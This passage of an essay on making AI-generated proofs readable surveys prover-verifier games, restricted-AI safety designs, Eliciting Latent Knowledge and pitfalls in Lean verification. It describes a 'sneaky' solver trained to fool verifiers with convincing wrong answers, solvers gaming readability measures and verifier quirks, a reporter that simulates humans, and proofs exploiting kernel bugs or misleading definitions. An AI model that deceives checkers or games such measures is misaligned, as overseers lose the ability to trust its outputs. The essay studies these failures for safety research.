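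Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version where the verifier commits to its scores first and the solver then responds as well as possible, the stable outcomes are exactly those with both properties. Language models do not satisfy these assumptions, so the theorem motivates the training but does not guarantee its result.

### What happened to human readers

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a solver with rewards for correct answers only. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still right. This happened because training neglected readability and did not reward brevity.

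They then measured the effect on people by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, collecting 15,983 judgments in all. Half the solutions from each stage of training were wrong, and the analysis excluded four contractors who did no better than guessing. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the work, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. Accuracy fell most on problems the solver couldn't reliably solve, where careful reading matters most.

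After several rounds of the game, people judged the helpful solver's solutions as accurately as the original model's. The helpful solver had also become much better at the problems, but its gain was only about half of what training for correctness alone had produced. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the legibility tax.

One of OpenAI's examples shows what a readable solution looked like. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The original model wrote that Shawna is 3² = 9 and her father 9 × 5 = 45, with almost no explanation. By the fifth round, the solver stated Aliya's age, derived Shawna's from it and then the father's, and named each person. The new solution is several times as long, so a reward for brevity would have discouraged it.

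The contractors never rated anything for training, so their improvement is evidence that readability for a small model carries over to people. The improvement surprised Kirchner and colleagues. Their test, which they describe as one of many possible ones, covers only one part of readability. Spotting a wrong solution to a school problem in 45 seconds is much easier than restating a research proof or reusing its ideas.

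### Where the game breaks down

The results depended on the verifier's size. They were similar for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the solver's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solver produced filler, repeatedly announcing that it would define some useful concepts. With a verifier as large as the solver, accuracy was high but readability was poor. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause of these failures. They also suggest that a tiny verifier may be unable to check anything, and that a solver can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

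The sneaky role seems to matter too. In another version, the solver had no role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score. The verifier became harder to fool in some respects, but people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. That comparison comes from a flawed pilot in which ten contractors went through the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Even so, it is a reason to be wary of simply maximizing a weak reader's approval.

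The solver can also satisfy the verifier through style. When Kirchner and colleagues used a reward that put correctness ahead of convincing the verifier, the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly diverged in style. They suspect that the verifier then learned to recognize the style instead of finding the error. In the main version, the difference in style shrank over the rounds.

If developers applied the game to Lean, the verifier would need to catch wrong definitions and statements, because Lean already checks the steps. Sneaky solutions moved toward this kind of mistake on their own. In an early round, the sneaky answer to the problem about Shawna claimed that 5 × 9 is 36, which Lean would reject. By the third round, the solver multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and reached 75 with correct arithmetic. Lean would accept that calculation, because the mistake is in how the solver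 translated the problem. Developers could train a verifier on such mistakes by altering definitions in files that people have already checked, as with the `≤` in `IsEven`.

### Separating the solver from the writer

Part of the legibility tax may come from asking one model to both solve a problem and explain the solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to find the answer and another to explain it, and Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only for correctness, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, and its score drops if it makes a wrong answer convincing.

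On 1,024 test problems, the translator kept the answer 99.8% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness only | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained with the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappears here, but the comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their single model did no reasoning before writing its proof, which may explain some of its poor score. They also ran no tests with people. Their evidence on readability is that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds.

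This division of labour suits formal proofs especially well, because Lean can check that the rewritten proof establishes the same theorem. The two editions of the Riemann proof followed a similar pattern, with a very long machine proof as the starting point and a separate version for readers.

Other successors change the checker. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a 2025 method called Self-Proving Models uses a hand-specified verifier that questions the trained model about each answer. This verifier must be hard for any possible solver to fool. The contractors in the OpenAI experiment instead measured average performance on the solutions that training produced, and that average can be high even if one rare trick always works.

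Most of this work either uses the verifier only for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for mistakes by a person reviewing a finished answer, and bounds the two kinds of failure separately. This setting is closer to that of a mathematician who has a guide to a machine proof.

### Several measures, and people held in reserve

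Developers can also combine measures. Adding the scores together works badly, because a solver can make up for a very low score on one measure with a very high score on another. In ImProver, for example, useless `have` statements could raise the mixed score. Requiring a minimum score on every measure is safer. The minimum should be modest, since good proofs differ in their strengths. No model in ProofRank led on more than two of its five measures.

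One trick can satisfy several measures at once. The same `omega` call satisfies a length measure, a ban on new definitions and a penalty for computation. If each measure required its own trick, and each trick appeared independently in one candidate in a thousand, only one in a billion would contain all three. Since the tricks overlap, adding a fourth formula of this sort would probably achieve less than adding a weak reader who has to explain where −449 comes from.

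Developers can also keep tests with human readers out of the reward and use them only as an audit, as Kirchner and colleagues did. The solver then gets no direct feedback on what persuades those readers. If it has learned to exploit the machine reader's quirks, human readers should do noticeably worse than the machine reader's scores predict.

An audit loses its value if developers keep retraining and retesting until a system passes. If an unreadable system has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes in 20 rounds is 64%. Audits also take a lot of people's time. The 45-second judgments add up to about 200 hours at most, which is manageable for school problems, but a comparable test for number theory would need hundreds of hours from specialists with little time to spare.

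| Measure | Trick it blocks | Trick that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Length, counting everything beyond a fixed library | Moving the argument into uncounted definitions or lemmas | Definitions that recur but mean nothing; one-line automation |
| Fixed vocabulary | Invented terms such as `Claim` and `State14` | One-line automation; lemmas with a dozen assumptions |
| Charge for unfolding and computation | `d20`, `toolkit` and very large case checks | A fast tactic that hides the reason |
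| Help with unseen theorems | Arbitrary cuts; lemmas that only the solver's own theorems cite | Lemmas and procedures that help machines but that nobody can follow |
| Success of a weaker machine reader | Leaving out reasons that the reader needs | Exploiting that reader's quirks |
| Several measures at once | Sacrificing one score for another | A trick that satisfies all of them |
| Human tests for auditing only | Learning from the reward what persuades people | Retesting until an unreadable system passes |

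### Why a measure without a reader falls short

The formulas in the upper rows have no reader in them, at least on the surface. There is a general argument that no such measure can fully resist optimization:

1. Readability is relative to a reader. Some outputs are clearer than others to one reader and less clear to another.
2. A reader-free measure gives an output the same score whoever reads it.
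3. If two readers rank a pair of outputs in opposite orders, the measure therefore ranks the pair wrongly for at least one of them.
4. So an output with a very high score may suit a reader other than the person who has to understand it.

Petrov and colleagues say that four of their five measures have no generally preferred direction. An expert may want the most compressed proof and supply the missing steps, while a novice needs those steps written out. Heavy calculation is tedious to check but less likely to skip a small step that matters. The difference in what readers need may be wider between people and machines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* suggests that a superhuman AI mathematician might consider two pages a perfectly adequate explanation of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem.

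The second premise is true by definition, but few real measures fit the definition, because the choice of language adds an unstated assumption about the reader. In Lean with Mathlib, the check of 100 squares takes 4 tokens and the parity proof takes 63. In a language without tactics, the check would need a hundred lines such as 37 × 37 = 4 × 342 + 1, which at nine tokens each comes to 900 tokens. The parity proof would also grow, but it has only a few calculations to spell out. Counting tokens in Lean in effect assumes a reader who can do a hundred multiplications without effort.

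Changing the language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but it can change the length of formal proofs by more than a constant. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* mentions pairs of systems that prove the same statements of a certain kind, yet translating proofs from one to the other can lengthen them faster than any computable function.

The third step follows by logic alone. The fourth is only that a high-scoring output may suit the wrong reader. How often this happens depends on how easily a solver finds such outputs. The `omega` proofs suggest that it isn't hard, since they perfectly suit someone who only wants to know that a result is true.

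The strongest reply is that all readers, however different, have limited memory and time. The same essay argues that even AI agents a billion times faster than people will have to follow compressible paths, since they can't handle proofs a googol (10¹⁰⁰) steps long either. Reading the 10¹⁰⁴ symbols of Mathlib's largest unfolded entry at a billion per second would take 10⁹⁵ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Any reader needs definitions, so a measure that rewards compression encourages something they all need.

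But these shared limits exclude only the most extreme outputs. A reader a billion times faster than a person would finish the original Riemann proof in a fiftieth of a second instead of 600 working days, and might see no reason to shorten it. A huge range of proofs are too hard for people to read but readable by some physically possible reader, and a solver can satisfy a measure based only on the shared limits with any of them.

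### Whether the machine reader is a human model

Developers can close that gap by setting the limits at human levels, for example by penalizing every assumption beyond the handful that a person can keep in mind. This puts information about people into the measure, which developers wanted to avoid by using formulas. How much this matters depends on what the solver can learn from the information, and it can learn almost nothing from the size of human memory about which mistakes an inspector would overlook.

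A fixed human library contains much more information, since Mathlib records hundreds of thousands of decisions about what deserves a name. But it does not represent how a person would react to a particular proof, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant meant by a human model. A solver must learn the library to prove anything with it, so measuring length relative to Mathlib gives it little extra information.

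A small language model trained on human text is a crude model of people, because it predicts what they write, including their objections and explanations. The results of the prover-verifier game support this. Solutions that were clear to the verifier were also clear to the contractors. In the flawed pilot, the contractors also found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, when the solver had become better at fooling a stronger verifier. If the small model is a good stand-in for people, its blind spots are probably evidence about theirs, and a solver that trains against it learns something about people's blind spots. The game also trains the solver to write convincing falsehoods, and in the main experiment a single network, given different prompts, was both the helpful and the sneaky solver.

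Developers could train the verifier only on Lean files that have no comments or descriptive names. That would remove most of its information about people, but what is hard for the verifier might then no longer resemble what is hard for people. The improvement that Kirchner and colleagues found does not settle whether this would happen, because their verifier had learned from derivations that people wrote.

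Verifiers that are too small or too large both fail, so developers have to find a size in between by testing the results on human readers. Each choice of size gives the solver a little information about those readers, though far less than a human rating of every proof would.

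## Restricted-AI designs that depend on readable output

Safety researchers have proposed restricting what AI systems learn about or what they do. People still have to use what these systems produce, so every design requires someone to read something. The table sorts five proposals by how much people must read, from least to most.

| What people must read | Design | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
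| An answer that a test or a program can confirm | STEM AI | Solves technical problems without learning about people |
| A specification | Provably safe systems | Writes programs with proofs that they meet the specification |
| A world model, and a specification | Guaranteed safe AI | Acts under a guarantee that holds if the world model is right |
| Theories about the world | Scientist AI | Explains observations and answers questions |
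| An explanation to learn from | Microscope AI | Learns to predict data, so that people can study what it learned |

### Answers that need no explanation

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes STEM AI, a system trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Hubinger cites Kumar and Garrabrant's case against human models as a reason to build it.

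People could check some of the system's answers without knowing how it found them. If it states that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, anyone with a computer can check this by multiplying the two numbers. Hubinger proposes no readability measure.

Few useful answers come with a complete test, and the more a test leaves out, the more people also need an explanation. For example, a drug may pass a two-year trial but harm patients after ten years, and a chemist who wants to foresee that has to understand how the drug works.

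Hubinger's safety case also involves reading, but of the network rather than its answers. Developers would use transparency tools, which show what a network computes internally, to check that the model thinks only about its technical problems. If they kept retraining until the tools showed no other thinking, they would be selecting partly for networks whose other thinking the tools miss.

Hubinger thinks STEM AI could bring enormous benefits, such as cures for major illnesses. Its main drawback is that it couldn't help align other AI systems with people, since it isn't supposed to think about people. It might therefore make dangerous technology easier to build without making it safer.

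### Specifications for provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful AI run only as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Computer chips would block all other code. AI would discover the algorithms and write the code and proofs, while people would write the specifications with AI's help.

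Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, nobody would have to read the code or the proofs. They point out that a complete checker for one proof language, Metamath, takes only 300 lines of Python. Their division of labour still requires people to be able to read the specification, because a person who can't tell what it means doesn't control it, but they don't propose a measure of its readability.

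Some specifications are easy to read, such as their example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They acknowledge that "don't drive humanity extinct" is much harder to formalize and suggest starting with easier specifications.

They also expect neural networks to be too messy to verify, so somebody has to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that does this for very small networks. It works in four steps:

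1. It looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. The network reads a list one item at a time and updates an internal state after each item.
2. It rescales and rotates the internal state to make the network's weights simpler.
3. It groups the internal states into clusters and interprets each cluster as a few bits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for short formulas that reproduce how the clusters change, and writes them as a Python program.

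MIPS, Michaud and colleagues' method, relies on program length as a readability measure. If the states form four clusters, for example, MIPS tries all 4! = 24 ways to label them with two bits and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. For binary addition, it rediscovered the carrying method taught in school. For summing the last five numbers in a list, it extracted a program that stores five numbers and adds them. Without the simplification in step 2, the program for the same task began with constants such as 198 and 483 and updated its variables with formulas like −b + c + 190. Both programs have 14 lines, so a line count doesn't distinguish them, though a symbol count would.

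Shortness worked reasonably well here because the tasks were tiny and the search compared few alternatives. Program length matters for safety only if people read the program instead of proving something about it, so the safety of Tegmark and Omohundro's design doesn't depend on length. If someone proves that the program with the odd constants meets its specification, it is as safe as the clean one. Michaud and colleagues wrote such a proof by hand for their binary adder.

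### World models and theories

Proving that a household robot never injures anyone requires a mathematical description of the effects of its movements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls this description the world model. The paper's designs combine it with a safety specification and a verifier, which produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

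"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide. For the world model, a black-box simulator ranks near the bottom, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited ranks much higher. For the verifier, the top level requires a proof short enough for people to read, but a footnote says that the level below, a proof that only a machine checks, is enough. The paper therefore calls for readable world models but explicitly does not require readable proofs. It gives no formula for readability and relies on the experts' judgment instead.

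A small error that an expert overlooks in the model can greatly weaken the guarantee because it compounds over many steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This lower bound is about 37% when ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000.

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest that the world model could instead list the things a person might do, and the verifier could check safety for each one. Such a model is easier to read and contains little information about how people think. It can also be too cautious. If the list includes stepping in front of a car at any moment, no moving car can meet the specification.

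They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, which suggests that accurate models are possible.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect Goodhart effects in specifications too, for example if developers use a simple stand-in for "harm". As one precaution, they require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that there is nothing left to optimize. Developers could treat proof length the same way, by setting a limit and giving no reward for going below it.

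*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals of its own. One part would produce theories that explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop it.

Scientist AI would prefer short theories. In its simplest form, this preference gives a theory T the following probability after the system has seen the data D:

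P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−|T|) × P(D | T)

Here |T| is the length of the theory in bits. A theory ten bits longer than its rival is equally probable only if it makes the data 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. The most probable theory minimizes the length of the two-part code described earlier.

This preference for short theories is a form of Occam's razor, and its main purpose is accurate prediction. It acts as a readability measure only if people also rely on short theories being easy to inspect. That reliance is inferred from the design, but the inference is natural because people would have to trust a theory they couldn't inspect. Like short programs, short theories can still be unreadable, because the shortest theory that fits the data may define quantities that mean nothing to a physicist.

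Dalrymple and colleagues mention a more direct readability measure for an earlier version of Bengio's approach. The system would favour theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with very little error. But if developers train both translators for low error, the translators could assign an arbitrary English word to each symbol, so that a law of motion becomes "river lamp seven river". This text would translate back perfectly but be useless to a reader. It would be harder to achieve low error this way with a translator that has learned only from human writing and never trains together with the theories.

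### Explanations from a microscope AI

Hubinger's microscope AI depends most heavily on readable output. Developers train a network to predict a dataset and use transparency tools to verify that it only predicts and doesn't search for ways to achieve something. People then use the same tools to study what the network has learned, and use that knowledge to make decisions themselves instead of having the system act.

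All of the benefit therefore depends on somebody understanding what the tools produce. A microscope AI is worthless if nobody can follow its output, whereas a STEM AI with the same fault could still supply a working drug. Hubinger doesn't mention any readability measure, but developers would probably need one, because a large network might contain millions of patterns and somebody has to decide which explanations are worth a person's time. A tool rewarded for short explanations could report that patients fall ill when "factor 12" is high, which is as unhelpful as `State14`.

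A proof checker protects less here than it does for theorems, because an explanation of a network or the world usually has no formal statement to check. A better test would be to give people the explanation and ask them to predict the network's output for new cases.

Hubinger sees two further difficulties. Predicting and optimizing are hard to separate, since a network that can identify a player's best move must in some sense search for it. It is also unclear whether better-informed people could compete with AI systems that act, though Hubinger thinks they might where a few important decisions matter most, as in running a company.

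### Penalties for complexity and computation

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines whether a preference for simplicity could make a network's knowledge available to people. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a network predicts what the security cameras will show. If thieves steal the diamond and tamper with a camera so that the picture looks normal, the network's internal state may still reflect the theft. Developers therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

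People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter do well on all of those cases: a direct translator, which reports what the first network represents about the diamond, and a human simulator, which works out what a person looking at the cameras would say. The two disagree when the cameras are misleading, which is when people need the reporter.

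Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing complex reporters. They hoped a direct translator would be simpler, because the first network has already worked out where the diamond is and the reporter only has to look it up. Their counterexample is a network that represents the world very differently from people. Translating from it may take a long program, which may grow with the network. A program that simulates a person stays about the same length however large the network is, so the penalty could favor simulation over translation.

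Suppose a human simulator takes 10 million bits to describe. If a translator for a small network takes 1 million bits, a penalty on description length selects the translator. If a translator for a far more capable network takes 100 million, the same penalty selects the human simulator. Developers who tested the penalty only on small networks would not have seen it fail.

A penalty on computation time, which they also considered, has a similar weakness. Finding one diamond in an enormous, unfamiliar model could take longer than simulating a person glancing at a screen, even though looking up an answer sounds faster than simulating a person's reasoning.

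These are worst cases, and Christiano and colleagues did not show that trained networks behave this way. They were looking for a method with no plausible way to fail, and neither penalty met that standard. Proof length and heartbeats in Lean closely resemble the two penalties, and the opaque `omega` proof that x ≤ −449 is very short and uses very few heartbeats.

### The statement is the most exposed part

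An expert who audits a world model reads far more than someone who reads a specification, so more can go wrong in the audit. But every guarantee rests on the statement of what the system has proved, and a mistake there can make a correct proof worthless. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if AI wrote it:

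1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel, the core program that checks proofs?

Machines can answer the last three questions, and their answers became more reliable during 2026. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. The proof also got past an older version of an independent checker, which had a different bug. The Lean developers posted a fix an hour after they received a minimal example.

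De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that by October, Lean came with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, the con-leche checker that later accepted the Riemann proof, under close human supervision, and also proved that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent. Tegmark and Omohundro had wanted to let AI write the code and the proofs "but not the proof-checker". Because the official kernel checked Claude's consistency proof, people don't have to trust Claude's code, but they do have to trust that the consistency theorem means what they think it means.

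Buzzard illustrates that question with a faulty version of Fermat's last theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The faulty version doesn't exclude 0, which is a natural number in Lean, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts it as a valid statement, but it is false and so can't be proved.

Mistakes that make a theorem false usually reveal themselves in this way. Mistakes that make it easier to prove are more dangerous, because the proof then goes through. Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, tested seven small Lean files, including one honest file, five that appear to prove 2 + 2 = 5, and one that calls 1 a prime number. Two of the misleading theorems could be written like this:

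```lean
theorem two_plus_two : (2 : Fin 1) + 2 = 5 := by decide

def MyPrime (n : Nat) : Prop := ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n
theorem one_is_prime : MyPrime 1 :=
  fun d h => Or.inr (Nat.dvd_one.mp h)
```

In Lean, `Fin 1` contains only 0 and every numeral in it means 0, so the first theorem amounts to 0 + 0 = 0. `MyPrime` requires every divisor of n to be 1 or n, but omits the condition that n is at least 2. A third file redefines the plus sign so that it adds an extra 1. These three files passed every automated check, including an independent kernel. Sonny's automated checks caught the other three tricks: an added axiom, a placeholder in place of a proof, and a setting that switches off the kernel.

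A correct calculation can also rest on a misleading definition. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a hypothetical textbook that defines m as the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such number exists, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. The textbook then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. A natural Lean translation uses `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set, or 0 if the set is empty. The set is empty here, so m is 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts the proof. Nothing in Lean's output shows that the textbook's m doesn't exist.

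Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether definitions of this kind make sense, even one that could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program eventually stops). This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but a cautious one could still require a proof that the number exists before translating.

The mismatches already mentioned between OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and its Lean version are in intermediate steps, not the main theorem. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem uses five, which is a weaker result. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But for a design like microscope AI, whose readers want to learn from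 the text, an unchecked step matters as much as an error in the theorem.

Statements in real projects can be far too long to check at a glance. One proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all of them carefully. He also says about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code don't state the paper's main theorem in Lean, though OpenAI never claimed they did.

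Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for most mistakes. If someone had defined one of the groups on the list incorrectly, the true group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The argument fails if a definition is too broad, because an entry that matched every group would make the theorem trivial.

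Having other AI systems check the statements has had mixed results. Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and the project used AI models to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who disagreed. In one book, for which Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, Jack McCarthy couldn't find any without a fatal error. *The Footprint Moved*, from the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, describes a more successful audit. AI agents compared the site's claims with its 26 Lean files, all of which six kernels had accepted, and found 13 claims that went further than the proofs. The site corrected them.

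Training with a reward could make such mismatches more common. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a system to translate mathematics into Lean, and counting a translated statement as correct if a prover proves it and it is as useful for other proofs as the original. The first condition alone would favour mistranslations that are easy to prove, like the claim about `MyPrime 1`. The usefulness condition removes many of these, but a slightly weakened lemma, such as the one with five derivatives, could easily pass both.

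### Writing the statement in vetted terms

The best defence is to write the theorem statement in a vocabulary that people have already checked, as Kim Morrison's proposed standard does with Mathlib. People should also write the statement before the solver starts. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones, and recommends checking both with a program called `comparator`, which verifies that a submitted proof establishes exactly the theorem in a separate, trusted file. The solver can then introduce any definitions in its proof, but it can't change what the theorem says.

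Someone still has to read the trusted file. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, say that learning to read Lean takes far less time than learning to write it. Their group practised with a game in which a language model produced two versions of a theorem, one faithful and one with a subtle error, and players had to find the error. Developers could use the same game to measure how reliably their reviewers catch planted errors.

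When Mathlib lacks a term, reviewers can ask for theorems that test the new definition. The faulty `IsEven` with `≤` passes the test that 6 is even, but nobody can prove that 7 is not. A few examples aren't enough if the solver knows them in advance, since a definition could be right for those numbers and wrong for the rest. A proof that `IsEven n` holds exactly when Mathlib's `Even n` does would show that the definition is correct for every n, but if Mathlib already has `Even`, the statement may as well use it.

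This defence works best where people have been building the vocabulary for years. Mathlib contains no definition of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. They suggest that AI could assemble a specification from smaller parts that people have audited. Safety engineers would then have something like their own Mathlib, but they would first have to agree on its definitions. Until then, the method suits narrow specifications, such as one that stops a DNA synthesizer from making any pathogen on a list.
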